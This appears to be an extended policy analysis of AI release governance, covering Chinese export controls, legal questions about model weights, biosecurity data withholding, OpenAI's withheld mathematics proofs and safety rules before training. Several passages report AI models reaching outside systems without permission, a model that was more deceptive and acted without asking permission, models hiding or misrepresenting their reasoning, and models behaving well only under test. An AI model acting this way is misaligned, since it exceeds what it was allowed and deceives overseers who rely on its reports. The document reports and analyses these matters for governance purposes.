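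The draft would forbid some exports outright. The list in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) includes AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China calls "core data". Leading general-purpose models would need a licence. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

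- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten best on measures such as performance, usage or safety

The first test uses the American threshold, but according to ChinaTalk no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters, so the second test matters far more in practice.

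Many Chinese developers build networks that activate only a small part of themselves for each token, so a model can be huge and still take little computation to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per training token. A model with two trillion parameters that activates 50 billion at a time and is trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit. If it used all its parameters every time, it would need 4.8 × 10²⁶, almost five times the limit. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could also stay just below two trillion.

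The ranking test is the vaguest because the draft does not name a ranking body, and a high rank on one narrow measure might be enough. The text model in the earlier example could therefore fall outside the Chinese computation test and still need a licence because it was popular.

Chinese officials cited misuse, loss of control and national interest as reasons for the proposed export controls. In the Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson said that malicious groups could use some of the technologies against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that oversight would keep AI under human control. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on leading models and chip designs are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, although Xi Jinping has said that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security.

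The draft leaves a good deal of room for open release. It excludes technology that is already public, and exports through open-sourcing would receive automatic licences, so in principle a company would register and then go ahead. Colville asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether this will mean extra paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open models. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the temporary system and completed open releases, according to a state media account cited by ITHome, a Chinese technology news site.

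China and the United States also define exports in nearly opposite ways. The Commerce Department's June directive treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, while the 2025 rule had exempted published weights. In ITHome's copy of the Chinese ministry's answers to reporters (2026), officials say that letting foreigners use a controlled model through an API or a website is not an export of the technology, but that installing the model abroad is. China's definition covers the transfer of weights, so it protects the developer's secrets, but it does not stop a foreign criminal from using the model through the API. The company would have to prevent that itself.

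The proposal may already have affected what companies release. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship model without releasing the weights. There are other possible causes. CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. Companies may also keep their best models closed to make money.

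ChinaTalk points out that the controls also give a company a reason to publish a large model before the rule becomes final, because they would not cover technology that is already public. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

Beijing had been moving towards something like this for months. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy under which companies would release basic models freely, submit leading ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends tiers, but based on safety tests rather than commercial or ideological grounds. Under the Chinese draft, a safe model could need a licence simply because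 it was among the best.

### Are weights a form of speech?

In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish model weights might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a prior restraint, and American courts are especially suspicious of it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

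The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999 because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a second appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but allowed the order because the order targeted what the program did.

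Weights are a harder case than source code, because a programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of numbers in the same way. A researcher might still publish weights so that other scientists can study them, which looks more like communication. Shevlane's argument for structured access drew on much the same distinction between information and tools, since weights are both. If courts follow the DVD decision, a rule against distributing models with specific dangerous abilities would probably have a better chance in court than a general licence requirement for publishing AI research.

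In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court also explained how a licensing system can respect free speech. Censors had to decide quickly, go to court promptly if they wanted to forbid a film, and prove their case there. Officials might struggle to meet these requirements if tests of an AI model are slow or inconclusive.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam thinks export controls can reduce the risks only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

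Governments can restrict a model most effectively before publication, when only the developer has the file. The Chinese government can do this with Chinese companies, and the United States could do it with American ones if Congress and the courts allowed it, but neither can easily do it in the other's territory. Since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, an American ban would mostly apply to files already public.

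The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, so it may not stop an American from downloading something the company has given away. Cheung and Wang go further and write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China takes advantage of this.

A new law could forbid American businesses to use or host certain models. Large companies would mostly obey, so the law could help keep Chinese software out of banks and power stations. Criminals would ignore it, as Amodei said when he opposed such a ban, though it might still inconvenience some of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each, they would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. People without their own specialised machines have to rent them, so a government could require American cloud companies to check what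 their customers run. An attacker could then rent abroad, use a stolen account or choose a smaller model.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only decides who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. The answer depends on whether an equivalent exists elsewhere. A US ban on Kimi K3 would do little to stop an attacker who could use another open model just as well, and if American companies stopped publishing open models, that other model would probably come from China. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could reach most of the leading developers before they publish. But each government now also sees its own open models as a way to gain influence abroad, which gives both a reason not to sign.

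## When are papers, data and results withheld, and on what grounds?

A ban on publishing weights would not cover papers and datasets, which can also help someone do harm. Biologists faced this problem with the H5N1 papers, and since 2022 researchers who apply AI to drugs, proteins and genomes have faced it too. They have usually published their main finding and restricted access to some of the material behind it.

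### Biology: publish the warning, restrict the material

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with software from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that searches for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. The company's staff realised they had never considered how someone might misuse their work. They found that their software could propose toxic molecules as well as medicines, but they did not make any of the toxic molecules.

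The researchers published their finding that drug-design software can be misused, intending it as a warning, but withheld the molecules they had generated. They admitted that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. They suggested that developers offer such models through an API, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, and provide code and data on request. Their decision fits Shevlane's view that partial withholding works better for facts than for know-how, since regulators and other companies can act on the finding without a list of molecules. But the warning also reached anyone who had not yet thought of such misuse.

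Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous requests. Wittmann and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, found that AI tools could help someone get past this software. They told the software's makers and helped them improve it before publishing the finding in *Science* in October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The improved software still missed some cases, so the details remained sensitive after publication.

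The researchers therefore gave the sensitive data and some of the code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and the checks depend on how hazardous the requested material is. Microsoft funded the arrangement, which includes a way to lift restrictions that are no longer needed. Scientists who want to check the work can apply to a body that did not write the paper, but IBBIS still has to judge their intentions from an application, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's customers.

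A developer can also withhold data from the model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025 with its weights, code and training data. The developers trained it on DNA from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They did this to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses, but it also makes the model less useful for legitimate research on those viruses.

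The genomes omitted from training are still in public databases. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues showed that further training could restore some of the capability the exclusion had removed. Excluding data therefore adds work for an attacker, and how much depends on how easily the attacker can find the missing genomes.

This is why Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues concentrated on new data in a proposal published in *Science* in February 2026. They suggested sorting biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the small part that could do most to give an AI model dangerous abilities. Many scientists already apply for access to human genetic data, which is restricted to protect patients' privacy. But someone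 must classify a dataset before its owner posts it, when its value for training future models may be uncertain.

### When companies withhold research to compete

Companies also hold back research that could help their competitors. *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Financial Times, 2025) drew on interviews with seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. They described a stricter review process, in which researchers had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published, and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said that the company had blocked a paper because it made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with its rivals.

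According to the same report, DeepMind also stopped a paper about a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it worried that publication would look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it gives the affected company time to fix them first. Both accounts could describe the same delay, and outsiders can't tell whether a paper was held back to protect users or to avoid a quarrel between companies.

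Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research that showed AI harming workers. An economist had left the company over this, and said in a parting message that his team was drifting towards advocacy. OpenAI disputed this and said it had broadened its economic research. If the economist was right, OpenAI was holding back evidence of harm, not material that could cause harm, which is what the biologists had removed. If a company runs ten studies of AI's effect on jobs, and publishes only the five that don't find serious losses, readers who don't know about the other five will be misled even if each published study is accurate.

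Commercial interests also delay the publication of results that nobody considers dangerous. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Jim Portegies blamed commercial interest for the secrecy around such proofs.

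### OpenAI's unpublished mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and many mathematicians disagreed over whether to withhold results until someone had checked them. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution, produced by an unreleased model, to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. OpenAI added in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, that the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company did not say which problems or when it would publish the solutions, and mathematicians complained that they could not verify the claim.

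OpenAI said that the model's pace had surprised its mathematicians, who were discussing how to inform the field and help it adapt. But OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, it spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject.

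OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which takes no payment and has no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members had accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

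AGMAI's advice of 29 September began by saying that the group did not approve of companies testing closed models on advanced research problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the group feared a two-tier system, in which laboratories with private models get ahead of everyone else. It still wanted results that already existed to be published quickly through normal academic channels, along with the prompts, the model's reasoning and the computing costs.

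OpenAI followed part of this advice on 6 October, when it posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. It included some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

The number of attempts matters because it is hard to judge a model's reliability from its successes alone. The 372 groups of results equal about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. But this is only a rough guide to the success rate, because one group may cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

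Without access to the model, mathematicians can check its proofs but not how it found them. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI also denied an academic's suggestion that the Navier–Stokes solution might draw on his unpublished work. Others lack the full record of prompts that would help them judge this dispute over credit.

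Some mathematicians thought OpenAI had published too much. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". AHM (2026) said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and urged them to stop collaborating with OpenAI. This objection is about who decides what mathematics is for, so faster publication would not answer it.

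### A proof held for checking

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It immediately published the model's output for two of them, including a disproof of a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. The third was a 1,147-page proof addressing the Millennium problem of showing that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI gave this proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

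*Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), a blog post by a critic at Columbia University, includes OpenAI's explanation for the delay. The model produced the proof on 9 September. Because the work was so long and complex, OpenAI waited until it had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. That version was ready on 16 October. AGMAI called for immediate release of the rest.

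A Lean check can establish that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the proof matches what its authors announced. On 6 October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes solution did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean version was probably a genuine solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The episode suggests that companies should check more carefully before they publish, but it also supports publishing, since Hansen's team could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had released both versions.

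The committee released the Yang–Mills Lean code, about a million lines, on 10 November and declared itself satisfied. But according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, it withheld the version written for people, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand", and no one had yet explained that decision. Within hours of the code's release, as Woit pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to write similar explanations from it, so keeping the original secret protected very little.

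On 25 November the committee published everything it held and defended the delay. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier work. They concluded that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period and release it with an assessment. But they accepted that physicists as a whole should set this policy, and promised not to delay anything else until it had been discussed.

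Woit was not persuaded, and argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had left misleading claims unchallenged. OpenAI had announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", physicists' main theory of particles and forces, but Woit found that the manuscript lacked the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. The committee had compared its delay to the few days moderators take before posting a paper online. One of Woit's readers replied that moderators do not publish the title and abstract of an extraordinary paper while hiding the rest.

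The reader's point seems right. The committee's checks were useful, but it could have done them before OpenAI announced the result. If OpenAI feared losing priority, it could have published a cryptographic hash of the proof, as Anthropic did with its software flaws, and said nothing else until the assessment was ready.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

The table compares the main cases by what their authors or owners held back and who could still see it.

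| Case | Material held back | Who decided | Main reason given | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery paper, 2022 | Toxic molecules | The authors | Misuse | The authors |
| DNA-screening paper, 2025 | Data and some code | The authors, with *Science*'s agreement | Misuse | Applicants approved by IBBIS |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Some viral genomes, left out of training | The developers | Misuse | Anyone, in public databases |
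| DeepMind's "strategic" papers, 2025 | Whole papers, for six months | Company reviewers | Competition, according to researchers | DeepMind |
| Yang–Mills proof, 2026 | The written proof | OpenAI, then the committee | Checking correctness and credit | OpenAI and the committee |

Company decisions are hard to interpret when the same action serves both safety and commercial interests, as with the GPT-3 interface. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". A company may be unable to prove that it has a safety reason without revealing the dangerous detail, so a company hiding a commercial reason can also refuse to give proof by claiming that the detail is dangerous.

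The length of a delay gives outsiders one clue to whether a company is withholding research for safety or for commercial advantage. A fixed six-month embargo makes commercial sense because a trade secret loses value as rivals catch up, but it doesn't make a dangerous method safe unless someone uses the time to build a defence. Wittmann's team used the time before publication to improve screening software, which outsiders can check. They can also ask whether the company warned the people at risk, and whether it withholds findings that embarrass it but could not help an attacker.

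To let outsiders check its reasons for withholding material, a company could state what kind of material it withheld, on which ground, who decided, and when it will review the decision. An outside reader bound by confidentiality could then examine the material and report whether the stated ground applies. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to show further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency, but it chose the advisers and did not promise to publish their advice.

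Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. But under terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A similar rule for research papers would let a reviewer say that a company had withheld a result for commercial reasons, without revealing the result. Companies would have little reason to accept such a rule voluntarily, because it would draw attention to the papers they most want to keep quiet.

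## Can release rules address dangers that arise before release?

The rules described so far mostly take effect when developers release a paper, dataset or model. This timing makes sense if the main danger is misuse by outsiders, who would have to steal an unreleased model to misuse it. If the main danger is loss of control, keeping the model inside the company may help much less, because the company still trains, tests and uses it.

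### Why release may be too late

The case for earlier rules depends on four claims:

- A model can do serious harm while only its developer has access to it.
- The developer may fail to prevent this harm or notice it in time.
- A rule about release does little to restrain the developer before release.
- A rule about training or internal use would reduce the danger.

Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without permission in 2026, which supports the first claim, at least for moderate harm. The second also has support. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic ran its models without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. A company may have a good reason to do this,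 such as finding out what a model could do for someone who had removed the safeguards, but a model can then have fewer restrictions before release than after.

None of this shows that a developer could permanently lose control of a model. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning is a forecast, and the incidents so far have been much smaller.

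The cause of the incidents is also uncertain. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions negligence and a technology that nobody can control as possible explanations. If the problem is negligence, companies can isolate their test systems better and watch them more closely. If more capable models are inherently harder to control, companies may have to stop training them until they have better methods.

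The third claim is only partly true, because companies plan ahead. A developer that expects a deceptive model to fail a release test has a reason to train it differently. But this incentive is weaker if the company can profit from using the model internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses risks under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The process covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

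A company that withholds a model may still continue developing it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and develop later versions from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. More training might correct the faults, but any danger during that training would arise before OpenAI's next release decision.

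### Safety cases before training continues

The same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a rule for this earlier period. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, so it can learn to earn rewards by cheating.

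OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. The paper argued that AI developers should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it. But people have often connected safety cases with deployment, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) does in its definition.

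A safety case for deployment can describe a finished model, but during training the model is still changing and may gain abilities its developer has not yet seen. A safety case for training therefore has to rest more on whether the developer could detect and contain bad behaviour.

OpenAI's guidelines call for safeguards during training, including stronger isolation of the computers used, live monitoring, and records of the model's actions that nobody can alter later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models can tell when they are being tested, because a model that can tell might behave well only during tests. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. A run would pause automatically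 if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

Because each manager has a veto, one unconvinced reviewer can stop the run. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, and OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or the earlier stage called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

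In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader process, which divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. With GPT-2, it used stages to decide how much of a model the public should get. It now also uses them to decide how much freedom a model should have inside the company.

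### Calls to slow development

Better procedures may not be enough if models improve faster than companies can learn to control them. In July 2026, employees of leading AI laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

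Amodei had become more worried because of the Hugging Face break-in and because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve their methods, but he did not call for training to stop.

His first step was to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

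Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but the most capable models would still exist inside the companies, where Amodei's concern about loss of control also applies.

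Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, Alberto reports, and the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Some readers suspected that Amodei was promoting Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's filing for that sale said his call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic did later delay the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, cites Anthropic's statement that it made this decision independently of any security incidents.

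In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved from voluntary steps to principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally.

### A common limit on pretraining

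Limiting capabilities requires a way to measure them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, the measure of prediction error that one critic had used to mock GPT-2. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, so better prediction is a sign that new abilities may appear.

A model's log-perplexity on a text is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table uses the scores reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the perplexities are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

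| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expected important new abilities in the last range but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected monitoring a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and gave finding a replacement for it as an example of such a milestone.

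A compute threshold can miss progress when better methods produce a more capable model with the same compute. Perplexity captures some of this progress, and a developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and stop the run partway through. But a model's perplexity score depends on how the company divides text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit.

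For example, suppose two models predict a 600-byte passage equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 90 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first model scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.69, so the second seems to have entered the dangerous range. Dividing by the number of bytes gives both models 0.15. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested a measure of this kind when his company published its own score. Companies would still need a common set of test text, and outsiders would need a way to check the results.

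A more serious problem is that models can improve without better pretraining. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

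In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also objected that developers would keep discovering better training methods while they waited, and could advance quickly once the limit was lifted or someone stole those methods. He thought that nobody knew how to get strong evidence that resuming was safe, and that this was unlikely to change soon. He preferred to cap the computing power available for AI development.

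The last of the four claims, that earlier rules would reduce the danger, therefore has the least evidence. Better isolation and monitoring would address failures that companies have already admitted. Slowing down gives companies more time, but the benefit depends on how they use it and whether their competitors slow down too. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised the issue of competitors in late November, when they called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that OpenAI had paused training, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

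### The dispute over unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed some of their companies' internal models could be released safely. The sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations of it. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could solve these problems, and some wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

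An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that responsibility begins during training, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

The sources are unnamed, so readers can't judge how close each person was to the tests or what interests they had. "Many employees" could mean a small share of the staff at two large companies, and Mills gives no test results that outsiders could check. Parts of the account are more plausible given what was already public. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, and Pachocki had written that monitoring would become harder. But neither shows that current models are impossible to control. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly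 from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Public testimony would make the claims easier to assess.

One option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently. This would not address the employees' worries well, because a model that is too hard to control for public release may also be too hard for its developer to use safely. Anthropic partly concedes this in its reply.

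### Scrutiny and concentrated power

Keeping models internal also makes it harder for outsiders to check them. People can test a model through an API without its weights, but they know an unreleased model mainly through its developer's account. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying of AI companies that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". Chan thought the tests that companies publish might not represent the conditions in which they had used their models.

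Internal use could also concentrate power. Mills describes how companies might offer products for business, science or mathematics without releasing the full model. The companies would then decide which problems their best systems worked on, and could use those systems to build better ones. Altman and Brockman argued that commercial competition limits concentrated power, but competition for customers does this less well if the strongest models are never for sale.

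These are good objections to secrecy, but they do not show that safety rules can safely wait until release. A company could delay training a more capable model and let outsiders study the models it already has. This would postpone the new model's benefits but avoid creating a more powerful system that only the company could use.

Shevlane had considered a related question at the end of his April 2022 thesis. If AI with general, human-like abilities could threaten humanity's existence, he doubted that people should develop it mainly as a scientific field. Research groups have few obligations to one another and publish each small advance. By the time one laboratory built such a system, others with enough computing power would therefore need only about one more paper's worth of innovation to build it too.

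Shevlane tentatively suggested making AI research more like drug development or chip design. Companies would keep their methods as trade secrets and sell access to the results. Governments would regulate how companies built AI and which capabilities they could offer. Academics would concentrate on understanding the models, including versions saved partway through training. He acknowledged that companies might not build AI safely and governments might regulate it badly.

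By late 2026 the commercial side of OpenAI and Anthropic worked much as Shevlane had imagined, but many of the proposed standards for training were still voluntary. Secrecy can slow the spread of methods to other laboratories, Shevlane's main concern, but it did not prevent the incidents inside the companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have some of the access to training that Shevlane wanted for academics. But they would mostly check a company's safety practices and models, whereas Shevlane also wanted academics to find out how the models work.

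## How do sharing rules affect which risks are noticed?

Rules about sharing research limit which risks people notice through the categories they define, the data they generate, the experts they involve and the sanctions they provide for. Similarly, an evaluator working inside an AI company can find only the problems that the terms of access let them look for.

### Four ways a rule directs attention

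A rule's categories affect which risks developers test for. Under the 2023 US order, a model could count as "dual-use" because it could help with weapons, but not because it tended to discriminate between job applicants, so a company deciding whether the definition covered its model did not need to test for discrimination. When a rule has a compute threshold, a developer whose model falls below it may not have to investigate at all.

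Sharing rules also affect what data exist about misuse. OpenAI had prepared for GPT-3's users to produce political disinformation. It found spam for dubious medical products, which it could detect because customers' text passed through its servers. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers has no such record.

Experts tend to find the kinds of problem they already know, such as the data-protection questions that NeurIPS ethics reviewers raised about the workload headband. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts, suggests how much the choice of experts can matter. Participants rated severity only for risks in their own field, but they could all pick any three of 24 risks as their top concerns for the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. People may worry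 more about risks outside their own expertise, or they may care about things the severity scale did not capture. Even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of participants, about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking, so two small panels could easily choose different priorities.

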